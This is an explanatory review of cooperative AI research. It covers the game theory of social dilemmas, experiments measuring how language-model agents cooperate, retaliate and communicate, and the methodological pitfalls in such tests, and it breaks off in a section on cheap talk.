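# Communication, trust and retaliation among cooperating artificial agents

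## What is being studied: the games, the agents and the question

Cooperative AI is the branch of AI research that studies how agents with different goals can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a firm, a ten-line program, or a language model negotiating a purchase for its user. Most experiments in the field put artificial agents into small games taken from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The experimenters record how often the agents cooperate, whether messages between them change anything, and how each agent acts after a partner has exploited it.

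### Origins

The experimental tradition goes back to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who around 1980 invited academics and computer hobbyists to send him programs for playing a repeated game called the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. The first tournament had 14 entries and the second had 63. Both were won by tit-for-tat, a very short program that cooperates on the first move and then copies its partner's last move. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Axelrod attributed its success to five properties: it never defected first, it retaliated, it forgave, it did not try to outscore its partner, and other players could easily work out what it was doing.

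The best-known successes of AI in games came in chess, go and two-player poker. These games are zero-sum: one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argued in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that such situations are rare in real life, but that machine learning had still leaned towards them. By their count, roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. They proposed a field devoted to the remaining cases, where interests partly agree and partly clash, and named four things agents would need there: understanding of one another, communication, the ability to make commitments, and institutions. Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation*, asked for US federal funding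 for a similar programme with more weight on cooperation between people and machines.

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguished the new field from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its user or builder intends. They call alignment a "vertical" problem, between one principal (the party an agent acts for) and its agent. Cooperative AI concerns the "horizontal" problem between several principals, and takes what each of them wants as given. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that solving alignment would not solve this second problem, because two perfectly obedient agents can still fight if the people behind them want incompatible things. They sort multi-agent failures into miscoordination (agents with the same goal who fail to act together), conflict (agents with different goals who miss an outcome that all would prefer)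 and collusion (unwelcome cooperation). For example, pricing algorithms at competing petrol stations can collude at motorists' expense.

Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim as an example of conflict. In this test, groups of language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases.

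### Four games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. Axelrod's payoffs, which many experimenters still use, are these, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent gets more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, while mutual cooperation would have given each 3. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all act selfishly. With these payoffs, two players also can't beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other, because each would average only 2.5 a round.

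Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, separates two motives for defecting. Greed is the wish to do better than mutual cooperation allows, and fear is the wish not to cooperate alone. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, with greed worth 2 points and fear worth 1 point in the table above.

In the stag hunt, the only motive for defecting is fear that the other player will defect. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone. In Dafoe and colleagues' version, a joint stag hunt pays 1 each, hunting hare pays 0 whatever the other does, and hunting stag alone pays −1.2. Nobody gains by deserting a partner who hunts stag, but hunting stag is worth the risk only if the hunter thinks the partner is more than about 55 per cent likely to join in (1.2 divided by 2.2). Baumann counts the stag hunt as a social dilemma, but under the stricter definition above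 it is closer to a problem of confidence in the partner.

In the trust game, a sender decides how much of their money to pass to a receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. Returning anything costs the receiver money, so a sender who expects the receiver to be purely self-interested passes nothing, and both lose the benefit of the tripling. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) cites human experiments in which senders pass about half of what they have on average, and receivers return about 37 per cent of the tripled sum. At those rates, a sender who passed 5 units out of 10 would get 5.55 back, slightly more than they sent.

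The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each member may contribute to a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three players. In effect, each player starts with 1 unit, and every unit in the pot returns half a unit to each of the three. A contributor therefore gives up 1 and gets 0.5 back, while the group receives 1.5 in total. Each player ends with 1.5 if all contribute and with 1 if none do. A lone free-rider ends with 2, and the two contributors end with 1 each.

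Retaliation is harder to target in a group than in a pair. When a player in a pair is defected against, only the other player can be responsible, and defecting in return hurts nobody else. A group member who stops contributing in response to a free-rider also hurts the other contributors. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) is limited to two-player games for this reason.

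### Why repetition can make cooperation pay

A self-interested player has no reason to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. Repeating the game can create a reason, because the partner can react in later rounds. A short calculation shows how much repetition is needed.

Suppose that after every round there is a fixed chance δ, the continuation probability, that the same two players meet for another. Suppose also that the partner plays grim trigger: it cooperates until the other player defects once, and then defects for good. Against this partner, steady cooperation earns 3 a round. A player who defects gets 5 in the current round, a gain of 2. From then on the best it can do is to defect as well, for 1 a round, which is a loss of 2 in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection when

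2 ≤ 2 × δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

When δ, the chance of another round, is 0.8, a player can expect four more rounds, and cooperating throughout earns a total of 15, compared with 9 for defecting. At δ = 0.3 the totals are about 4.3 and 5.4, so defecting earns more. In Axelrod's second tournament, δ was far above the value at which the two totals are equal. The announced rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last, so a player could expect 288 further rounds.

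The figure of 0.5 holds for these payoffs and for this partner. Against tit-for-tat the threshold is two-thirds, because a player can defect once, score 0 in the next round while tit-for-tat retaliates, and then return to mutual cooperation. That yields 5 over the two rounds, against 3 + 3δ for cooperating in both. The calculation also assumes that the players don't know which round is the last. If they did, a defection in that round couldn't be punished, so both should defect there. Defecting in the round before it would then not change what happens in the last round, so both should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

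Permanent mutual defection is still an equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. If the partner defects in every round regardless, cooperating in any round earns 0 instead of 1 and does not improve later payoffs, so the best reply is to defect in every round too, however high the continuation probability. In theory, cooperation is possible in the repeated game but not guaranteed, so only an experiment can show which outcome a particular pair of agents will reach.

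### Signalling, trust, reciprocity and punishment

A cooperation rate lumps together several kinds of conduct that need separate tests.

Signalling is an attempt to change what another agent expects. In the Stag Hunt, for example, one hunter might announce "stag" before the hunt. The message is cheap talk, meaning that it doesn't change the payoffs or bind the sender. The partner still has reason to believe it, because if the partner does believe it and hunts stag, the announcer's best move is to hunt stag too. Dafoe and colleagues call such a message self-committing. The partner has no such reason to believe "I will cooperate" before a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who intends to defect would also like its partner to cooperate.

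Trust means accepting a risk that depends on someone else's conduct, as when the sender passes 5 units before learning how much will come back. The experimenter can measure trust by the amount the sender passes.

In direct reciprocity, an agent treats a partner as that partner has treated it. Tit-for-tat is the standard example. Indirect reciprocity responds to how an agent has treated third parties, as when a lender turns away a stranger who has defaulted on others. Costly punishment is different from both. A contributor to the public goods game might see the payoffs and then spend 0.2 units to take 0.6 away from a free-rider, which leaves the contributor with less at the end of that round than if it had done nothing. Tit-for-tat also retaliates when it answers a defection with a defection, but it only withdraws cooperation, and it earns more in that round than it would by cooperating.

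A single move is seldom enough to identify an agent's strategy. Tit-for-tat and a program that always defects both defect after a partner defects, so an experimenter who never pairs them with a cooperative partner could not tell them apart.

### Three kinds of agent

Fixed programs follow a rule that someone wrote out in full. They are valuable as evidence because anyone can read the rule and run it again. Knight and colleagues recovered the surviving code for all 63 entries in Axelrod's second tournament and replayed the event 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the replays, and a more elaborate relative by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so Axelrod might have announced a different winner by chance. The replay also exposed a bug in the program that originally came second. After the bug was corrected, the program came twelfth.

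Results of this kind hold for a known strategy against a known set of opponents, and they depend a good deal on which opponents are included. Many of the 1980 entrants knew how the first tournament had gone and built programs that resembled tit-for-tat or cooperated well with it, and the average cooperation rate in the replays was 75 per cent. When Knight and colleagues pooled the old entries with 209 newer strategies, the best of the old ones, Borufsen's program, finished sixteenth.

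A reinforcement learner starts without a strategy and develops one by trial and error, doing more of whatever has brought reward. Researchers can therefore use learners to find out what behaviour a set of incentives produces under a given learning method. In Baumann's experiments, learners that began by cooperating a quarter of the time drifted into defection in several simple games. Baumann then added a planning agent that gave extra rewards and penalties, and the learners came to cooperate. In some of the games, they kept cooperating after Baumann switched the planner off. The weakness of such results is that they depend on the learning rule as well as the game. Hammond and colleagues judged in early 2025 that methods for influencing what other agents learn worked only with fairly simple learners in simple environments, and that nobody had really applied them to language models.

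Language models choose a move in response to a written description of the game. Tewolde and colleagues see this as an advantage for comparing sets of rules, because the same model can play under any rules that someone can put into words. Programmers have to build a fixed program or a reinforcement learner for particular rules, and it is hard to say what would count as the same agent under different ones. Companies also now use language models to buy and negotiate, so results from testing them need less extrapolation to real use.

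They offer less stability. Affonso ran 25 models through 38 games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated most, at 71.5 per cent, and GPT-5 Nano least, at 1.5 per cent. Coordination scores hardly varied. Over successive releases, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent among OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent in Google's Flash line. A measured rate therefore applies to a snapshot, meaning one dated release of a model, and is of little use in predicting the rate of the next release.

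The width of Affonso's range calls for some caution, because Claude Opus 4.6 and the other frontier models played only fixed strategies, once per pairing, while the cheaper models also played one another. Some of the gap could come from this difference in opponents, but probably not much, since GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even straight after its partner had cooperated.

### Agent design and structural features

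A group of agents may cooperate because of how the agents are designed or because of the structure of their situation. Agent design covers what the builder fixes: the learning rule, the training, the memory and any standing instructions. Structural features are properties of the interaction, such as the payoffs, whether the same players meet again, or whether they can see each other's past acts. There is some reason to expect a result produced by structure to recur with the next agent in the same situation, whereas the next software update may remove a result produced by design.

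To separate the effect of the game from the effect of the agents' design, researchers can change one and hold the other fixed. Tewolde and colleagues gave six language models the same instruction, to maximise their own points, in four social dilemmas. They scaled the payoffs so that 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for universal cooperation. The average score was 0.07 when the games were played once and 0.59 when they were repeated with a continuation probability of 0.8. The agents and their instructions were the same in both conditions, so repetition caused the rise. Within the repeated games, the averages ranged from 0.50 for GPT-4o to 0.65 for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched off. This smaller spread reflects the models' design if it is real, but the margins of error overlap.

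Studies usually differ in more than one way, which makes their results hard to compare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in the one-shot games of Tewolde and colleagues, but cooperated about 70 per cent of the time in Affonso's ten-round games. Affonso's prompt also contained only the rules, the history and a question, with no instruction to maximise points. The two figures therefore cannot separate the effect of repetition, which is part of the game's structure, from that of the instruction, which is part of the study's design.

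A structural feature may affect only some agents. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of their decisions with a fixed partner and in 28.5 per cent when partners kept changing, as one would expect if they cared about being repaid. Most of the language models showed no such drop. Qwen cooperated in every round of both conditions, Gemma's cooperation fell from 93 to 88 per cent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 per cent. However, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shifted systematically with the partner's strategy and reputation across several model families, so it would be premature to conclude that language models ignore their situation.

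*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) addresses the question directly with a game in which group members must reach a joint target or risk losing whatever they have kept. A prompt that states the target and the number of rounds suggests an equal split, so an agent that merely reproduces that split will look cooperative. The researchers therefore vary the risk, among other checks, to see whether contributions change in response.

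## Setting up a test: what the experimenter's choices do to the result

The experimenter decides how long the game lasts, what the agents know about it, what they should aim for, how the rules are worded and whom the agents will face. Some of these choices change the game itself, so a rational agent should respond to them, while others change only the description and in theory should make no difference. Both kinds can change the cooperation rate of language models by tens of percentage points.

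### How long the game lasts

One-shot play shows what an agent does when its partner can't reward or punish it later, and each game is an independent observation. But current models leave little variation to study. The models Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always defected in such games. Most models did the same in *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that casts AI safety risks as small games, when its 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas were presented as payoffs with no story. Repeated play lets the experimenter watch agents retaliate and forgive, but the result then depends on what the agents know about when the game will end.

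An experimenter can announce the last round. Every game then has the same length, and the final round shows which agents cooperate only when more rounds are to come. Affonso announced ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 per cent of first rounds, stayed above 54 per cent through the ninth, and fell to zero in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 began near 100 per cent and still cooperated in 56.9 per cent of last rounds. That may reflect a stable tendency to cooperate or a failure to reason backwards from the end, and Affonso's design does not distinguish between the two.

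A random ending removes the last round as a special case, but the agent has to understand the odds. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) states them in the prompt, as a 70 per cent chance of another round. A model can misjudge the odds even when they are stated plainly. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces the reasoning of a Gemini model in a tournament where each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last. The model calculated an expected length of four rounds, but the correct figure is 1.33. At a continuation probability of 0.25, defecting scores higher than cooperating even against grim trigger, so the model's apparent strategic patience resulted from an arithmetic error.

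Comparisons between games with an announced length and games that end at random should match the expected number of rounds, as *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) did. A game with a continuation probability of 0.8 lasts five rounds on average, so the matching game is one announced to last five rounds.

The experimenter can also hide the game's length, but then the theory for a known ending no longer applies. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game ran for 15 rounds, but the prompt gave only the current round number. The first version of the paper scored the models against the theory's prediction of constant defection. The second version withdrew that comparison because the players could not reason back from a last round they did not know about.

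### Whether moves sometimes go wrong

Some experimenters flip a small share of moves at random to imitate accidents in real dealings and see whether cooperation can recover from them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had language models write complete strategies, turned these into programs and ran matches of 1,000 rounds. Without errors, pairs of programs written to be "cooperative" earned 3.00 points a round with GPT-4o's strategies and 2.99 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. When each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped, the figures fell to 2.62 and 2.07.

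Two agents that always tried to cooperate would have earned 2.89 under the same errors, so most of the loss came from the programs' reactions to accidental defections. Two tit-for-tat players average about 2.25 in a long match with errors, because after each accidental defection they take turns retaliating until another error stops them.

When the experimenter adds errors, a single defection no longer shows what an agent intended. The experimenter also has to decide whether to warn the agents about these errors, since an unwarned agent has every reason to interpret an accidental defection as hostile.

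### What the agents are told to want

Telling an agent to maximise its own points makes the payoffs in the table its goal, so the experimenter can compare its play with theory. Without a stated goal, the test shows how the model behaves by default, but the experimenter doesn't know what it is trying to achieve and so can't assume that a cooperative move is a mistake.

A persona, a line or paragraph that gives the model an identity, also sets a goal, and it can determine whether the model cooperates at all. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small open-weight models. Two of them, Gemma-2 and Qwen3-8B, cooperated in every round with a plain persona and in none with a self-interested one.

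The layout of the persona can matter as much as its content. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, described the same strategic, payoff-maximising character in a paragraph and in a bulleted list. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list. Most reformatting is harmless, but an experimenter can't tell in advance which changes will matter. In Bin Tareaf's tests, changes to presentation alone shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to content did so in 56 of 111.

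Personas also don't reliably change behavior in the direction their wording suggests. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) told each agent in one line that it was either cooperative or selfish. Qwen3 and Grok 4.20 cooperated more when told they were selfish.

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, used richer characters. They invented 20 Portuguese people, including a trusting 21-year-old and an unemployed man in debt. Four small models played each character in a conversational Prisoner's Dilemma against a GPT-4.1 mini partner. Both sides cooperated in about 74 per cent of rounds. Phi4 and Ministral mostly cooperated whichever character they played, so the choice of model limited the persona's effect. The "analytical" characters exploited the partner most, but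 there were only two of them.

### Wording, language and the size of the numbers

A neutral description of the game keeps moral associations out of the test. A story is closer to the situations where people will use these agents, but it adds considerations that the payoffs leave out. In an early study from 2024, described in *Framing the Game* (2025), Lorè and Heydari found that GPT-3.5 responded strongly to context, GPT-4 responded mainly to the game's structure, and LLaMA-2 grasped the structure better than GPT-3.5 but still responded to context.

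More recent results are mixed. In *GT-HarmBench*, adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story made 14 models more self-interested on average, and the share of choices that were best for the group fell by 10.6 percentage points. Ye and colleagues compared neutral, moralised and risk-based wordings of the same payoff table. The largest gap in cooperation between wordings was 19.3 points for GPT-5.2 but 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) recast a public goods game as a community project and found no significant change in the main pattern. Llama-3.3-70B kept contributing, and o1-mini contributed somewhat more but still mostly defected.

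Payoff size offers a sharper test than wording because theory gives an exact prediction. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game unchanged, so it should not affect behaviour. Han and colleagues multiplied a table of prison penalties by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Across these factors, Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27.4 to 91.0 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37.1 to 45.2. The average over all five models varied by only 15.4 percentage points, because some models became more cooperative where others became less so.

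The persona's effect also depended on the size of the penalties. When no penalty exceeded 1, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the selfish persona, but at larger penalties they cooperated more under the cooperative one. The cause is unknown. Small decimals may be unusual in the models' training text, or the story and persona may influence the models more when the numbers are tiny.

The same experiment was run in five languages, and in every model the effect of payoff size differed by a factor of about two between languages. This difference cannot be attributed to language alone, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the agent to maximise its reward, a flaw carried over from an earlier framework's templates.

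### Familiar games and recalled answers

So much has been written about the Prisoner's Dilemma that a language model has very likely read the standard advice, which is to defect if the game is played once, use tit-for-tat if it repeats, and defect in the last round. A model that repeats this advice can look like a good strategist without working anything out. Gemini may have done this in the reasoning described above, where it recommended tit-for-tat because of its record in repeated games, even though the game was too short for that strategy to help.

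Experimenters usually disguise the game as a precaution. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* called the two actions blue and yellow and never named the game. This stops the words "cooperate" and "defect" from influencing the answer, but the game's structure is still recognisable. In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) turned the dilemma into a story about plane-crash survivors deciding whether to hunt together, with no numerical payoffs. Cooperation stayed high, and the models correctly identified the game when asked.

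Relabelling can also introduce its own effects. In Bin Tareaf's tests, listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. Affonso randomised the labels, which at least keeps a label's effect from favouring the same action in every game.

A better check is to change the payoffs so that the textbook answer loses points. Bin Tareaf made cooperation the best move in every round, whatever the partner did. Qwen3-32B then always cooperated in the first nine rounds but defected in 32 per cent of tenth rounds, although it gained nothing by defecting.

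He did the same with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, and people tend to reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected anything less. Only one of the twelve models, the only one trained for reasoning, used that threshold. Qwen3-32B's threshold was close to the human one. It rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, even though rejecting them would have earned it more.

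Even this check is only partial. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, including 10 points when rejection would have earned it 40. Accepting that offer was neither the textbook answer nor the profitable one, so ignoring the payoffs is not in itself evidence of recall. A correct response doesn't rule out recall either, since the altered game may resemble another one in the training text.

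### Choosing the opponent

If the opponents are fixed programs, every agent faces the same opposition and the experimenter knows exactly what provoked each move. Self-play, in which a model plays a copy of itself, is useful for studying what happens when many people deploy the same product. Cross-play between different models is closer to an open market but takes more games, because six models make 21 pairings if each also plays itself.

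The choice of opponent affects how large other effects appear. Rewriting the persona description from a paragraph to a list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27.1 points against four fixed programs and by 75.2 points in self-play. Ye and colleagues found that the effect was also larger in self-play for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but slightly smaller for DeepSeek. One would expect a larger effect in self-play because both players get the altered prompt and then react to each other's moves. A model that seems safe with a given prompt against fixed programs may therefore behave quite differently against a copy of itself.

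### Counting observations

In a repeated game, each move depends on the moves before it, and the two players' decisions depend on each other, so the independent unit is the whole game, not the round. Treating rounds as independent observations makes a result look far more certain than it is.

Suppose an agent plays 100 ten-round games under prompt A, cooperating in every round of 60 games and defecting in every round of the other 40. Its cooperation rate is 60 per cent. The first move of each game determines the other nine, so there are effectively 100 observations. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, and the 95 per cent interval runs from about 50 to 70. If all 1,000 moves were independent, the standard error would be 1.5 points and the interval would run from 57 to 63.

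Suppose prompt B gives 54 per cent, again with all-or-nothing games. The difference of 6 points is 2.7 standard errors if we treat each round as an independent observation, which is significant by most journals' standards. If we treat each game as one observation instead, the difference is only 0.9 standard errors, and chance could easily produce it. Real agents seldom play all-or-nothing games, so the true loss of information usually lies between these extremes. Resampling whole games, as Han and colleagues did, avoids the need to guess the size of that loss.

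The split-or-steal study has 2,400 rounds, but they come from only 160 games, one for each combination of four models, 20 characters and two settings for the randomness of the output. The two analytical characters together account for only 16 of those games.

Running more games with the same prompt doesn't show how much the result depends on that prompt. Bin Tareaf ran Qwen3-14B 30 times with the standard prompt and got a steady 85 per cent cooperation. Cooperation fell by 58 percentage points when the two actions changed places, a drop that could not have been predicted from the 30 runs.

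### Two ways to score agents

The simplest score is an agent's average payoff over all its opponents. It suits someone choosing an agent to play a known set of opponents, but it rewards exploiting opponents that might not last. Replicator dynamics accounts for this by modelling a population in which types that earn more than average become more common.

Take three fixed programs that play ten-round games with the standard payoffs, each also meeting a copy of itself:

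| Points earned by | vs tit-for-tat | vs always-defect | vs always-cooperate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23.0 |
| **Always-defect** | 14 | 10 | 50 | 24.7 |
| **Always-cooperate** | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20.0 |

Always-defect has the highest average, almost entirely because it earns 50 points against always-cooperate. If each program begins with a third of a population, and every generation multiplies its share by its earnings divided by the population's average earnings, always-defect grows to about 41 per cent. As always-cooperate becomes scarce, always-defect increasingly meets opponents against which it earns only 10 or 14 points. It then dies out, leaving about 86 per cent tit-for-tat and 14 per cent always-cooperate.

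In replicator dynamics, the starting mix can change which strategy wins. If tit-for-tat begins with 5 per cent of the population and the other two strategies share the rest equally, always-defect takes over. A ranking from replicator dynamics therefore needs to be reported with its starting shares, just as an average score needs a list of opponents. Tewolde and colleagues report both kinds of score. Willis and colleagues instead used a small population in which chance partly determines which agents are copied or replaced, so a successful type can still disappear.

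### A checklist for reading a study

- **Ending:** Find out whether the agents knew the last round, and check that the theoretical benchmark assumes the same knowledge.
- **Prompt:** Look for the full text, including any goal or persona. For translated prompts, check that the goal is the same in every language.
- **Variation:** See whether the result held under a second wording, a different order of actions and another payoff scale.
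- **Recall:** Look for a version in which the textbook answer loses points. New labels alone are weak evidence.
- **Opponents:** Note whether the agents met fixed programs, copies of themselves or other models.
- **Unreadable replies:** Check how the researchers scored them. Han and colleagues asked again up to twice and then recorded a defection, but capped such cases at 2 per cent.
- **Sample size:** Count games, and be wary of any margin of error based on rounds.
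- **Scope:** Compare the claim with the checks behind it. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests a hypothesis, stronger ones when it is meant to explain a cause, and the strongest when it is meant to guide policy.

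## Testing communication: do messages inform, and are promises kept?

Agents often cooperate more when they can exchange messages. The messages may give them information about each other, but the extra text may also change a model's output regardless of its content, or the instructions for the channel may suggest which answer the experimenter wants. Experimenters can test these explanations separately, and game theory predicts in which games agents could have reason to communicate honestly.

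### When an agent can believe cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a sender who knows a fact that a receiver needs, when the two want somewhat different things. The sender reveals only which range the fact falls in.

Suppose a warehouse's agent knows how many units a shop will sell next week, and that any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The shop wants to order exactly that number, but the agent wants it to order 10 more. Each side is worse off the further the order is from its own target, in either direction. If the shop took exact figures at face value, the agent would add 10 to each, so the shop can't rely on them. It can rely on two rough messages, "under 30" and "over 30", which it answers with orders for 15 and 65, the middle of each range. When sales will be exactly 30, the agent would like an order for 40, which is 25 away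 from both. Below 30 it prefers the order for 15, and above 30 it prefers the order for 65, so it has no reason to lie. If the agent wanted the shop to order 25 units too many, no dividing line would work and the shop would learn nothing.

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two views common among economists: that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes, and that nobody should believe it because it doesn't directly affect payoffs.

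The same reasoning applies when agents say what they intend to do. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 55 per cent likely to join in. Suppose a hunter puts that chance at 40 per cent, and then the partner announces "stag". Suppose also that every partner who means to hunt stag would announce it, as would half of those who mean to hunt hare. Out of 100 partners, 40 would make the announcement sincerely and 30 insincerely. The chance rises to 40 in 70, or 57 per cent, so the hunter should go for the stag. A message can therefore be worth acting on even if it is often false.

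In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, no amount of belief is enough, because defecting pays more even against a partner who is certain to cooperate.

Honesty is easier in some stag hunts than in others. If hunting hare earns the same number of points whatever the partner does, a hare hunter gains nothing by announcing "stag". In some experiments, however, a hare hunter gets 3 points if the partner hunts stag and 1 if the partner hunts hare. It then gains 2 points by persuading the partner to hunt stag, so it too would like to say "stag". An honest speaker would still want to keep its word, but the listener has more reason to doubt it.

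In theory, communication may not help even where it could. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to make its messages informative, and if the messages are random, the receiver is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium.

Where talk fails, a costly signal may work. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are. Everyone will say "good", so the firm needs a signal that a poor worker would find too costly to fake. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an entry fee can serve as such a signal. Suppose the continuation probability is 0.8 and the partner plays grim trigger with anyone who pays the fee and defects against everyone else. Before subtracting the fee, a program that always defects earns 9 if the partner plays grim trigger and 5 if the partner defects, a gain of 4. A program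 that plays grim trigger earns 15 and 4, a gain of 11. A fee of 6 is therefore worth paying only for the grim-trigger program.

Repetition can also make free messages more credible, because a partner can compare a promise with the act that follows and stop cooperating with a liar. (Messages about third parties raise further problems, which belong with reputation.)

### Why sending and listening need separate tests

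Researchers faced the problem of measuring communication before language models could play these games. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues trained reinforcement learners to divide a set of items that each side valued differently. The learners could make formal offers and exchange symbols that initially had no meaning. Learners rewarded only for their own share learned to negotiate with the offers but made no effective use of the symbols. In the same game, learners rewarded for the joint total did learn to communicate with the symbols, so the difference came from the rewards.

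Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, showed that researchers can easily mistake other behaviour for communication. They distinguished signalling, in which an agent's messages are related to what it has observed or will do, from listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. In some simple games, learning agents sent messages that predicted their own next action, but their partners ignored the messages. This can happen when the same network chooses both the message and the action, because anything that influences one is likely to influence the other.

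When a language model writes "I will cooperate" and then cooperates, its message is informative, but its partner might have cooperated without it. To establish that agents communicate, an experimenter needs to compare play with and without the channel, measure how well messages predict actions, and then change the messages to see whether the receiver responds.

### Comparing play with and without a channel

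Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran this comparison with a four-player stag hunt. Each player got 10 points if all four hunted stag. Otherwise, stag hunters got nothing and hare hunters got 3 each. Hunting stag therefore gives a higher expected score only if the chance that all three others hunt stag is above 30 per cent. If the others decide independently, each must be about 67 per cent likely to hunt stag.

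The groups consisted of four different models: Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Without messages, none of them hunted stag. When each could broadcast one word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7 per cent. In cooperative rounds, 73 per cent of the messages were "stag". In groups of two pairs of related models, cooperation rose from 52.2 per cent without messages to 100 per cent with them.

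Theory predicts that talk should help in this game, because a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do and so gains nothing by lying. The size of the effect is less certain. Madmoun and Lahlou describe the experiment as a pilot and don't state how many games it contained. Their prompts also differed in more than whether agents could send messages. The message prompt told agents to send a word that would help them coordinate, and the action prompt asked whether the others' words signalled an intent to cooperate. The prompt for silent play contained neither sentence and gave the number of rounds as ten, although the pilot games lasted three. A better control would give both groups the same advice about coordination and let only one of them exchange messages.

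Madmoun and Lahlou also added one-word messages to a public goods game in which players could pay to punish each other. When the pot was multiplied by 1.6, messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of what players could give, but average payoffs fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. They attribute the fall to exploitation and punishment of agents who signalled cooperation. Measuring only contributions would have made the messages look beneficial. When the pot was multiplied by 4, messages raised contributions from 55 to 100 per cent. But with four players, each token contributed at this multiplier returns one full token to the contributor, so players gain nothing by free-riding and the game is no longer a social dilemma.

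*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 19,200 ten-round games between copies of four small models. The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt, Snowdrift, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome, and Harmony, in which cooperation is best whatever the partner does. Each game came in six settings, such as a business deal or a team project. In half of the games, each agent sent one sentence before every round.

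Their main measure was switching, the share of rounds in which an agent changed its act from the round before. Averaged over all models, games and settings, switching fell from 63.8 per cent without messages to 18.9 per cent with them. The models differed a great deal:

| Model | Switching without messages | Switching with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 94% | 11% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 92% | 18% |
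| Falcon 3 7B | 37% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 17% |

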